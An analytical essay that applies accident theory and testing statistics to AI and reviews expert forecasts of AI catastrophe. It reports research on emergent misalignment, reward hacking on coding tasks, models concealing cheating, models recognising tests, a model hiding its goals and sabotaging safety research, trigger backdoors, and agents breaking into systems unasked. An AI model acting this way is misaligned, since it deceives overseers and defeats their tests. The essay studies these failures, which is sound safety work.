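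Nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents the theory covers. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether an oil refinery is complex, and both might be tempted to call it complex after it explodes. Hopkins also thinks the theory applies to very few accidents, and Perrow partly agrees. By Perrow's own account, management failures caused Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and complexity and coupling only made the accidents worse.

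In 1984 Perrow anticipated a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed two years later, but it was not the kind of accident his theory describes.

Even Perrow's leading example, Three Mile Island, is open to dispute. Hopkins re-examined it in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). Downer argues that if thousands of identical reactors ran for a thousand years, another accident like it would still be unlikely. That may be true of the exact combination of faults, but the most dangerous part of that combination had already occurred at Davis-Besse.

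### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people on board, eight of them seriously injured.

Downer uses this flight to define what he calls an epistemic accident, which happens because a reasonable belief about a technology turns out to be false. A single structure, the aircraft's metal skin, failed from metal fatigue, which engineers had studied for more than a century. The accident did not involve an unusual combination of minor faults.

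Boeing's engineers expected the aircraft to survive a crack in its skin. They had divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square, bordered by metal "tear straps" that would redirect a crack, so that the skin would flap open over one panel and let the air out safely. The design also allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches across two panels. They believed that no fatigue crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between routine inspections.

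They had evidence for this. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage to imitate a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's design life, and found no major cracks. Tests of an older airframe also went as predicted.

The accident showed that many tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets could suddenly join into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps did not stop. The glue between the metal sheets had bonded badly on early 737s. Over 19 years, salty Hawaiian air had corroded the gaps, which put more strain on the rivets. The section Boeing tested in its laboratory was new, dry and properly glued. Flight 243's aircraft failed after 89,680 flights, about 60% of the pressure cycles the test section had survived.

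The mistaken belief had also made the problem harder to find. According to *Boeing 737-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, officials left the thin fuselage skin out of a programme of special inspections for older aircraft because they assumed that a ruptured skin would flap open and be obvious.

The FAA's account makes it hard to fully accept Downer's view that the accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks in several joints, including the one directly opposite the joint that failed on flight 243. Boeing recommended wider inspections, but the FAA made them compulsory for only two joints. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin, damaged rivets or other signs of corrosion on almost every 737 in Aloha's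 fleet. One passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but had not told the crew. The official investigation report, the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, attributed the accident to Aloha's maintenance programme.

Both explanations seem partly right. People knew that the joints corroded and cracked, but not how suddenly the cracks could join or how much of the aircraft could then come off. Better maintenance would probably have saved this aircraft, but it would not have corrected the belief about tear straps, on which the safety of other 737s also depended.

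An epistemic accident is likely to happen again until someone finds the mistake, because other aircraft share the flaw. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up and fell into the Mediterranean, and investigators could not identify the cause. After another Comet broke up that April, they found that stress concentrated at the corners of the square windows had cracked the fuselage. This likelihood of recurrence is one of several contrasts Downer draws between epistemic accidents and Perrow's normal accidents.

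| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why analysts miss it | The parts can interact in too many ways to examine | They rely on a well-supported belief that is false |
| Where it is more likely | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Whether it will happen again | The same combination probably won't | It probably will, until someone finds the false belief |
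| What engineers learn | Little that is new about the parts | That they need to revise a theory or a design rule |

### The limits of testing

More testing might seem to be the answer to a false belief, but there is a limit to what a clean record can prove. Suppose that a system fails in each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 5%:

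(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

A thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

The trials also have to be independent. Boeing's 150,000 pressure cycles were not, because all of them used the same piece of fuselage. If the glue on that piece was sound, it was sound in every cycle. The test therefore had a sample size of one for differences between fuselages, and by the exact formula a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The engineers had to rely on their theory of fatigue, which was wrong, to apply the result to the rest of the fleet.

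When a failure would be intolerable, testing software for long enough to show that it is reliable becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examine programs on which lives depend, such as those that control aircraft. Aviation regulators may want a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running continuously about 340 years. Installing several separately written programs isn't enough to solve the problem, because engineers would then have to prove that the programs don't fail together.

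The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. If it completes 10,000 independent test tasks without causing harm, its developer can be 95% confident that it causes harm in fewer than about three tasks in 10,000. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, the test results are compatible with up to 300 harmful events daily. This bound holds only if the customers' tasks resemble those in the test. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks from advanced AI models depend heavily on context and may appear only after release. For those risks, running more of the same tests would help no more than another 150,000 cycles in Boeing's dry laboratory would have.

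### Interacting AI systems

Maas, a legal scholar, applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. He argued that AI systems are complex because even their designers often can't explain the systems' decisions, and tightly coupled because they may act faster than a person can respond. For example, competing military systems could react to one another and escalate a conflict without anyone intending it, a "flash war" similar to the sudden crashes that trading algorithms have caused in financial markets. He also warned that automatic monitors and tripwires add parts that can themselves fail, and that operators may trust them too much. In the 2003 Gulf War, the crews of semi-autonomous Patriot missile batteries approved attacks on friendly aircraft.

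When Maas was writing, few AI systems took long series of actions on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what may happen when many advanced agents do so at once. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents meant to compete may collude. Developers can't rule out these failures by testing each agent alone. Suppose twenty hospitals use agents to order medicine, and a supplier's agent divides scarce stock in proportion to the size of each order. Each hospital's agent then has a reason to order more than the hospital needs. The orders grow, the shortage looks worse, and the agents increase their orders again, even though every agent, like every part of the Mars lander, has done what its designers asked.

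Using one agent to check another may help less than it seems to. If both are copies of the same model, they may share a weakness, and the second may approve the first one's mistake. Similarly, having three engines gives an airliner less protection if all three are missing their sealing rings. Using different models would probably be safer, though developers would still need evidence that the models don't make the same mistakes.

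Neither theory fits AI exactly. Maas notes that some uses are loosely coupled, such as advice to a court on sentencing, where officials have time to notice an error before anyone acts on it. A chatbot is similar if its user reads the answer and then decides what to do, but an agent with access to a company's servers is less so. In his definition, Perrow also assumes that everyone is trying hard to be safe. If a company hurries a product to market and ignores its own engineers' warnings, a resulting accident would be more like Bhopal.

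Perrow's theory is also too reassuring when applied to AI agents. In his account, faults that are harmless on their own combine by chance, so any one combination is very unlikely. But an AI agent that tries one route after another may quickly find a gap that random faults would almost never reach.

Downer's theory applies to AI most clearly where developers rely on beliefs with solid evidence behind them. AI is highly innovative, so his argument implies that some of those beliefs will turn out to be false. But an accident is epistemic only if the false belief was well-founded. Boeing had tests, decades of experience with aluminium and an established theory of how cracks grow, whereas AI developers often release a model while openly admitting that they don't understand how it works. If the model then causes a kind of harm they knew they couldn't rule out, the accident isn't epistemic, because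 they took a known risk instead of relying on a well-founded belief that proved false.

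## What makes AI failures harder to foresee

AI developers struggle to explain their models because nobody designed the models part by part. An engineer who designs a relief valve chooses its materials and opening pressure, and can work out from the drawings how it might stick. Developers of a language model choose the training text and a way of scoring the model's answers, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers in the model until the answers score well. The developers have no equivalent of the engineer's drawings, so they learn how the model fails mostly by testing it.

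### Side effects of training

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported a failure they had found by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had an undisclosed security flaw.

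The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected. But when they asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want, it gave itself 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but the change showed up in its answers to harmless questions. When they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should rule the world, and when they posed as someone who had had enough of their husband, it suggested poisoning him.

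Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment. The model gave clearly malicious answers about 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team also changed the training data to find the cause, and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the results.

| Training data | Broad misalignment afterwards |
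|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no warning to the user | Strong |
| Only 500 different examples of the same kind | Little |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | None found |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching purposes | Little or none |
| Insecure code only when a certain trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |

The same flawed code did little damage when the user had asked for it, so the apparent deceit seems to matter as well as the flaws.

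Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. A small survey can't show that nobody expected it, but it tests foresight better than asking people afterwards, when they already know the answer. Some researchers did expect training to generalise in strange ways, but that general expectation would not have led anyone to test a code-writing model by asking it about husbands.

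Insecure code is an artificial case, since few companies would deliberately train a model on it. Later experiments came closer to ordinary practice. Evans describes a study in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on the company's usual coding exercises, some of which allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, then behaved badly in unrelated ways, and tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Their experiment with cheating on real coding tasks made the model more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not malicious in general.

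To explain the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten, one of which they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Evans suggests that a model might fall back on such characters because its training text contains many people who are bad in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when asked for Python code.

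*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether the persona fully explains what the model does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the account altogether and argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 questions was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after training. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the answers perfectly and 0 that it didn't help rank them. They also found that rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

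This is good evidence that the effect follows rules, but weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen it. Li and colleagues knew what they were looking for and that the training data were harmful, and they reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. A developer can use their method to predict which questions a known failure will affect most, but Betley's team did not know there was a failure to look for. The effect is also sensitive to details that seem trivial. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once when they trained it on good financial advice, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

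A fairer test of foresight is to forecast the side effects of training before running it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperativeness and spitefulness, one at a time in three models and measured how the other traits changed. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative, for example, also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, made without seeing the results, had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual effects. The effects of the same fine-tuning on other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. A developer can therefore learn something from a trial on a cheaper model, but only about the traits someone has thought to measure.

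### Routes that designers leave open

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task and receives a reward that depends on the result. The reward only partly describes what the developers want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, even behaviour that doesn't accomplish the intended task. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

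*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is wrong from cases in which the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the system earn it without doing the task. A typing error can cause the first kind. Grey and Segerie recount that OpenAI accidentally changed a plus to a minus in the reward while training GPT-2, an early language model. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

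The second kind is common in programming exercises. Developers usually copy a public software project, restore it to a date before a known bug was fixed, and reward the agent if its own fix passes hidden tests. The copy may still contain the project's later history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model asked to fix a bug in the Django web framework looked up the official fix in that history and applied it. In another exercise, a model copied the finished program from a folder that the developers had forgotten to remove. The developers deleted the leftover files.

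Such gaps are hard to avoid. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports finding programming tasks that would accept a wrong solution in samples from three benchmarks: 23 of 100 tasks in a well-known one, 9 of 112 in a second and 2 of 62 in a third. More capable models may still exploit such gaps. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged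 from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

Blocking the known routes makes cheating rarer but harder to predict. Suppose that a task has ten ways to cheat, and that an agent has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the designers foresee and block eight of the ways, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, a large improvement. But before the change, most of the cheating would have used one of those eight ways, and any that still happens will use one the designers didn't foresee.

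*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which models looked for loopholes in simulated systems of rules, including ones for drug patents and credit cards. New rules were then added to close the loopholes they found. The models reached their best scores early, but the number of loopholes kept rising over 100 rounds. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of a trick without changing why it was rewarded, so the models complied with the wording and kept exploiting the system. They stopped only when a new rule fixed the reward itself.

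Designers can look for the gaps before the agent finds them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers set a separate "hack agent" to search their coding exercises for leaks, closed what it found, and repeated the process until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. This is probably the best available answer, and it must have removed many routes that no person would have listed. But it covers only what one searcher could find, and a later model with more skill or more time may find other exploits.

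Models also differ in whether they cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games with a deliberate loophole, and in one set-up two of the five never used it. The other three often needed several games to discover it, so an evaluator who stopped after the first game could have seen no cheating from any of the five. Once those three had used the loophole, they were much more likely to use it again.

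### Tests that models can recognise

A test is useful only if the model behaves much as it will once deployed. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models sometimes write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a task looks like a test. The rates vary widely between models and tests. The models' training text includes a great deal about AI evaluation, and many tests are easy to spot because they are tidier or more dramatic than real work.

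A model's recognition of a test matters if it changes what the model does. Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code only after a trigger, and the models behaved normally in every test that left the trigger out, which shows how complete the change can be. The team added the trigger deliberately, but a model can give different accounts of itself to different audiences without anyone planting one. 80,000 Hours reports a case from Anthropic's experiment with cheating in which a user asked the model about its goals. The model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't be happy with this, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

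The effect on a safety test can be large. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks and always behaves well in those. Its rate of harm in the test is

0.1 × 1% = 0.1%,

a tenth of the true rate. In 1,000 test tasks the developer should see about ten harmful acts, but will see one on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. A larger test doesn't help. After 100,000 tasks the developer will have a precise estimate of the wrong number.

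A test may also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats the test as a puzzle with nothing at stake might cheat more freely than it would in a customer's accounts. METR could hardly have recorded so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol during an evaluation if leading models reliably behaved well whenever they suspected a test. Evans adds that current models are "not super strategic" and often write down their plans, so a person who reads the reasoning isn't deceived. He does not count on this lasting, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

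### Many copies with a short life

Engineers have a fair idea of the conditions a passenger aircraft will meet, but people use the same language model to write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and pass the time. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the creator of such a model has "only seen a fraction of possible uses", and that nobody can anticipate every way to make it go wrong.

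AI models change too quickly for people to learn how they fail by using them. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check their scores in a paper of August 2026, and two months later Hunter and colleagues were using Opus 5.5. Experience with one version may not apply to the next. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly malicious, but it had a weaker effect on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none on the smaller GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for answers in code. Even two copies of one model, trained separately on the same data, can end up misaligned to different degrees, according to Evans. By contrast, a Boeing 737 flew for 19 years before its skin tore open over Hawaii, and engineers could apply what they learned to hundreds of similar aircraft still flying.

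All copies of a model share its flaws, so there may be little warning before many of them fail. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals check prescriptions with 1,000 different systems, and that each system has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous failure in any year. About ten fail every year, and doctors soon learn what the failures look like. Now suppose that all the hospitals use one model, with a flaw that has a 1% chance each year of making all 1,000 hospitals' systems fail at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without any.

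Buying models from different companies should reduce this danger, though perhaps by less than a buyer would expect from the number of companies. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron on the same examples, and found that the side effects had an average correlation of about 0.69 between models. Rival companies would not train on the same examples, so the figure may overstate how much commercial models have in common.

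An advantage of identical copies is that a developer can correct a model once and replace every copy on its own servers, whereas a mechanic has to inspect every aircraft in a fleet. The correction may be easy. Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 200 good examples, which removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But a correction helps only after somebody has noticed the flaw, and it doesn't reach copies that other people have downloaded. Hooker points out that anyone who can keep training a released model can also undo the developer's work.

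### The chess argument

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and still say that the outcome is predictable even if the moves are not, as in a game against the chess engine Stockfish. But people can reliably predict that Stockfish will win because of what they know about chess, and they know much less about a contest with an advanced AI.

To begin with, they know what Stockfish is trying to do. They also know how much better it is, because chess players have ratings based on past games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the standard formula gives that player an expected score (counting a draw as half a win) of

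1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In chess, a player with a 400-point lead in Elo rating has an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead raises it to 0.99. But chess is a closed game in which both sides start with equal armies, the rules never change, and the human can't win by unplugging the computer. Even in chess, skill can't make up for every disadvantage. The best program, for example, would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only its king and pawns.

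Nobody has comparable knowledge of a future AI's goal. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did not behave like a player with a single aim. Evans describes it as a mixture of personas, some helpful and some malicious. A defender of the argument can reply that the goal hardly matters, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. That is a reason to expect some conflict with people, but it doesn't show how far a particular system would take that conflict. The gap in skill is also unknown, because there are no past contests from which to calculate a rating. People start with a very large advantage because they control the power stations and the computers, but the real world has no rule book that lists every move an AI system might make.

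Without that knowledge, it is hard to say what would count against the argument. Anyone who doubts that Stockfish will win can test this by playing it. But if a prediction about AI specifies no goal, level of skill or date, then bad behavior by a model seems to confirm it, while good behavior doesn't count against it because the model may only be waiting to act. The prediction could still be true, but the confidence people rightly have in Stockfish doesn't carry over to it. It needs support from evidence about the goals and abilities of real systems.

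The argument works much better in a programming test, where the goal is the score, the developers can measure the agent's skill, and the agent has a limited set of tools. Someone could have correctly predicted that more capable agents would reach high scores in ways no one had listed. But that prediction is only about the score, and a high score is very different from a catastrophe.

### Accident classes described in advance

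Despite these difficulties, theorists have described some AI failures early. Dario Amodei and several colleagues described reward hacking in a 2016 paper, about ten years before the models in *Maco-RL* copied their answers. *AI Finds A Way* still cites that paper to define the term. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and reveals different aims once it is strong. Anthropic's model did something like the first part of this when it hid its goal from the user, but it wrote its plan where researchers could read it and never became strong enough for the second part.

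A fair assessment would also count the warnings that have not come true, but nobody seems to have kept a complete list. The early descriptions also gave little detail beyond the general class of accident. The builders of a programming exercise could not have learned from the 2016 paper that an agent would find the answer in a project's version history. But because the class had a name and a known mechanism, Xiaomi's developers could build an agent to look for new examples of it. No one was looking for emergent misalignment, and Betley's team found it only because, after the model refused to give them a napalm recipe, they asked it harmless questions, such as what a bored person could do.

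## What experts have forecast, and how far they agree

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say what kind it was. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely such a catastrophe was. In a survey from 2012 to 2014, philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields put the chance at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the risk of extinction at 5–10%. AI Impacts lists this result among evidence which "doesn't point to specific scenarios".

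### The 2020 survey of scenarios

Clarke and his colleagues wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. They offered five scenarios:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose control of the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
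- AI leads to a war that causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The researchers divided 100% among these five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other"; medians needn't add up to 100%. The means were 15% to 18% for each listed scenario and 25% for "other".

Although these averages are similar, individual researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Estimates for the single hostile AI differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. If the researchers had disagreed completely, with six equal groups each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Their median confidence in their own answers was also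 low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

Most of the "other" scenarios that researchers described had no public write-up, though at least a few were variations on the listed ones. The respondents gave more weight to unlisted possibilities than the students who saw the shortened fault trees for a car did, but nobody can check whether 25% was enough.

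The survey has limits that Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. The scenarios overlapped, and the definition of a catastrophe included any disaster that people could have avoided by using AI differently, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. It is unclear whether respondents read the definition that way. All the respondents worked on AI risk, and 44% of those invited didn't answer. Also, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since entering the field, perhaps because they had come to think that something else would go wrong first.

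### The 2025 Delphi survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy, a threshold far below extinction.

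| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. That chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, but it could be not much higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%, if most of the catastrophes occur in the same few futures.

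The table also doesn't rank the forms an accident could take. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons, so an expert who imagined a blackout and one who imagined a pandemic could both have answered 21%. "Dangerous capabilities" covers many of the same events, plus those in which no human intends the harm. Competition between developers is a cause that could lead to almost any form of accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

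When each expert named three top concerns from the whole list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of the experts named. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the leading answer got about twice as many votes as it would have by chance.

Press coverage made the danger sound more definite. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would become able to make dangerous weapons or would do harm "that could kill millions". A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also have met the experts' threshold. Estimates depend heavily on the threshold. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters killing more than 800 million people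 put the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

### Forecasts from autumn 2026

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that many people in the AI industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many top researchers and executives considered a major incident inevitable. OpenAI told Axios that it did not treat the scenarios in its own exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

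Curi's sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean ten people or a hundred. They may well know things that outsiders don't, since they see models before release. But no one can check how often they have been right before, as one could with named forecasters.

In November Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, describes this as an attack on the electricity supply that causes "a massive brownout" and takes down the world's financial system, or power grids, for an extended period. Omni's Swedish summary of the interview, *AI-gudfadern varnar för ”Tjornobyl”-händelse*, gives the blackout and a week-long halt of the financial system as alternative examples, with neither causing the other. The difference would matter to a bank, because generators would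 help it in a blackout but not if an attacker had corrupted its records.

Hinton also left open whether AI systems would attack on their own or under somebody's direction, so the event could be an accident or misuse. He expects people to recover from it, but later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a significant chance AI would exterminate humanity and that a superintelligent system would have "many ways" to do it. Hinton has put the probability of such an outcome at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who offers numbers like that is "just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) recounts. Readers may need to treat his date for the "Chernobyl" with the same caution.

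The two forecasts have deadlines, so events can test them, at least roughly. Hinton's forecast of a blackout, for example, can be checked at the end of 2027. But neither forecast specifies how many people have to lose power, for how long, or how much of the work an AI system has to do, so borderline cases will be hard to judge. If human hackers used an AI model to write some of their code and cut off one city's power for an afternoon, Hinton's supporters might say his forecast had come true, while his critics might call it an ordinary cyberattack.

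### The case against an imminent disaster

Hinton's record includes at least one confident mistake. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ them. That mistake isn't much evidence about his forecasts on other subjects. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in October 2026. Hinton answered him, and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

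Some critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this view but also describes dozens of employees who had sounded increasingly frightened over several months, though it calls their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that both companies renewed their safety appeals in June 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive is a good reason to give a company's warning less weight, but it doesn't make the warning false. Greg Notch, who called Amodei's swarm of agents "far-fetched", would gain more by playing the threat up, because his company, Expel, sells protection against hackers. However, Entrepreneur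 quotes his verdict without his reasons.

John Halstead gives a reason for his view, which makes it easier to examine. He told Transformer in 2025 that past cyberattacks have done fairly little damage by the standards of global disasters. Even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya is a tenth of the threshold in the Delphi survey.

How much this shows depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as the damage they do increases. Suppose an attack on the scale of NotPetya happens once in ten years. If attacks that do ten times as much damage are ten times rarer, a $100 billion attack happens once a century, and the chance of one in any five years is about 5%. If they are a hundred times rarer, the chance is about 0.5%. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks 21%, so they must either have expected AI to change the historical pattern considerably or have been thinking of other harms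 in the same category, such as an engineered virus.

Halstead also doubted that AI systems were capable enough. An attack on critical infrastructure involves many different tasks in unfamiliar, poorly documented surroundings, which he called "a very high capability bar". Juraj Jánošík of the security firm ESET thought that AI was far from acting without a person to give it a purpose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that early attempts to have an AI break into a network had given poor results. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, which undermined these doubts. It did less to weaken the argument from cost, since breaking into a platform for software developers is a much smaller undertaking than shutting down a country's banks.

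Schneier wasn't worried, unlike the companies that signed the open letter of August 2026, but he too expected the danger to be greatest in the near future. He expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, because they can use AI to find and repair flaws in software before release, but he called the period before then "kind of scary". Axios reported that the companies similarly described a "limited window" for strengthening defences.

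### Evidence or headlines

By autumn 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other people's computers, "cyberattack" had become the usual prediction for the first AI disaster. Landymore reports that Hinton mentioned these break-ins as a cause for concern. People tend to judge an event as likely when examples come easily to mind. Saeri and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own survey, where overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. They suggest that familiar or striking risks outside an expert's own field may have attracted extra votes.

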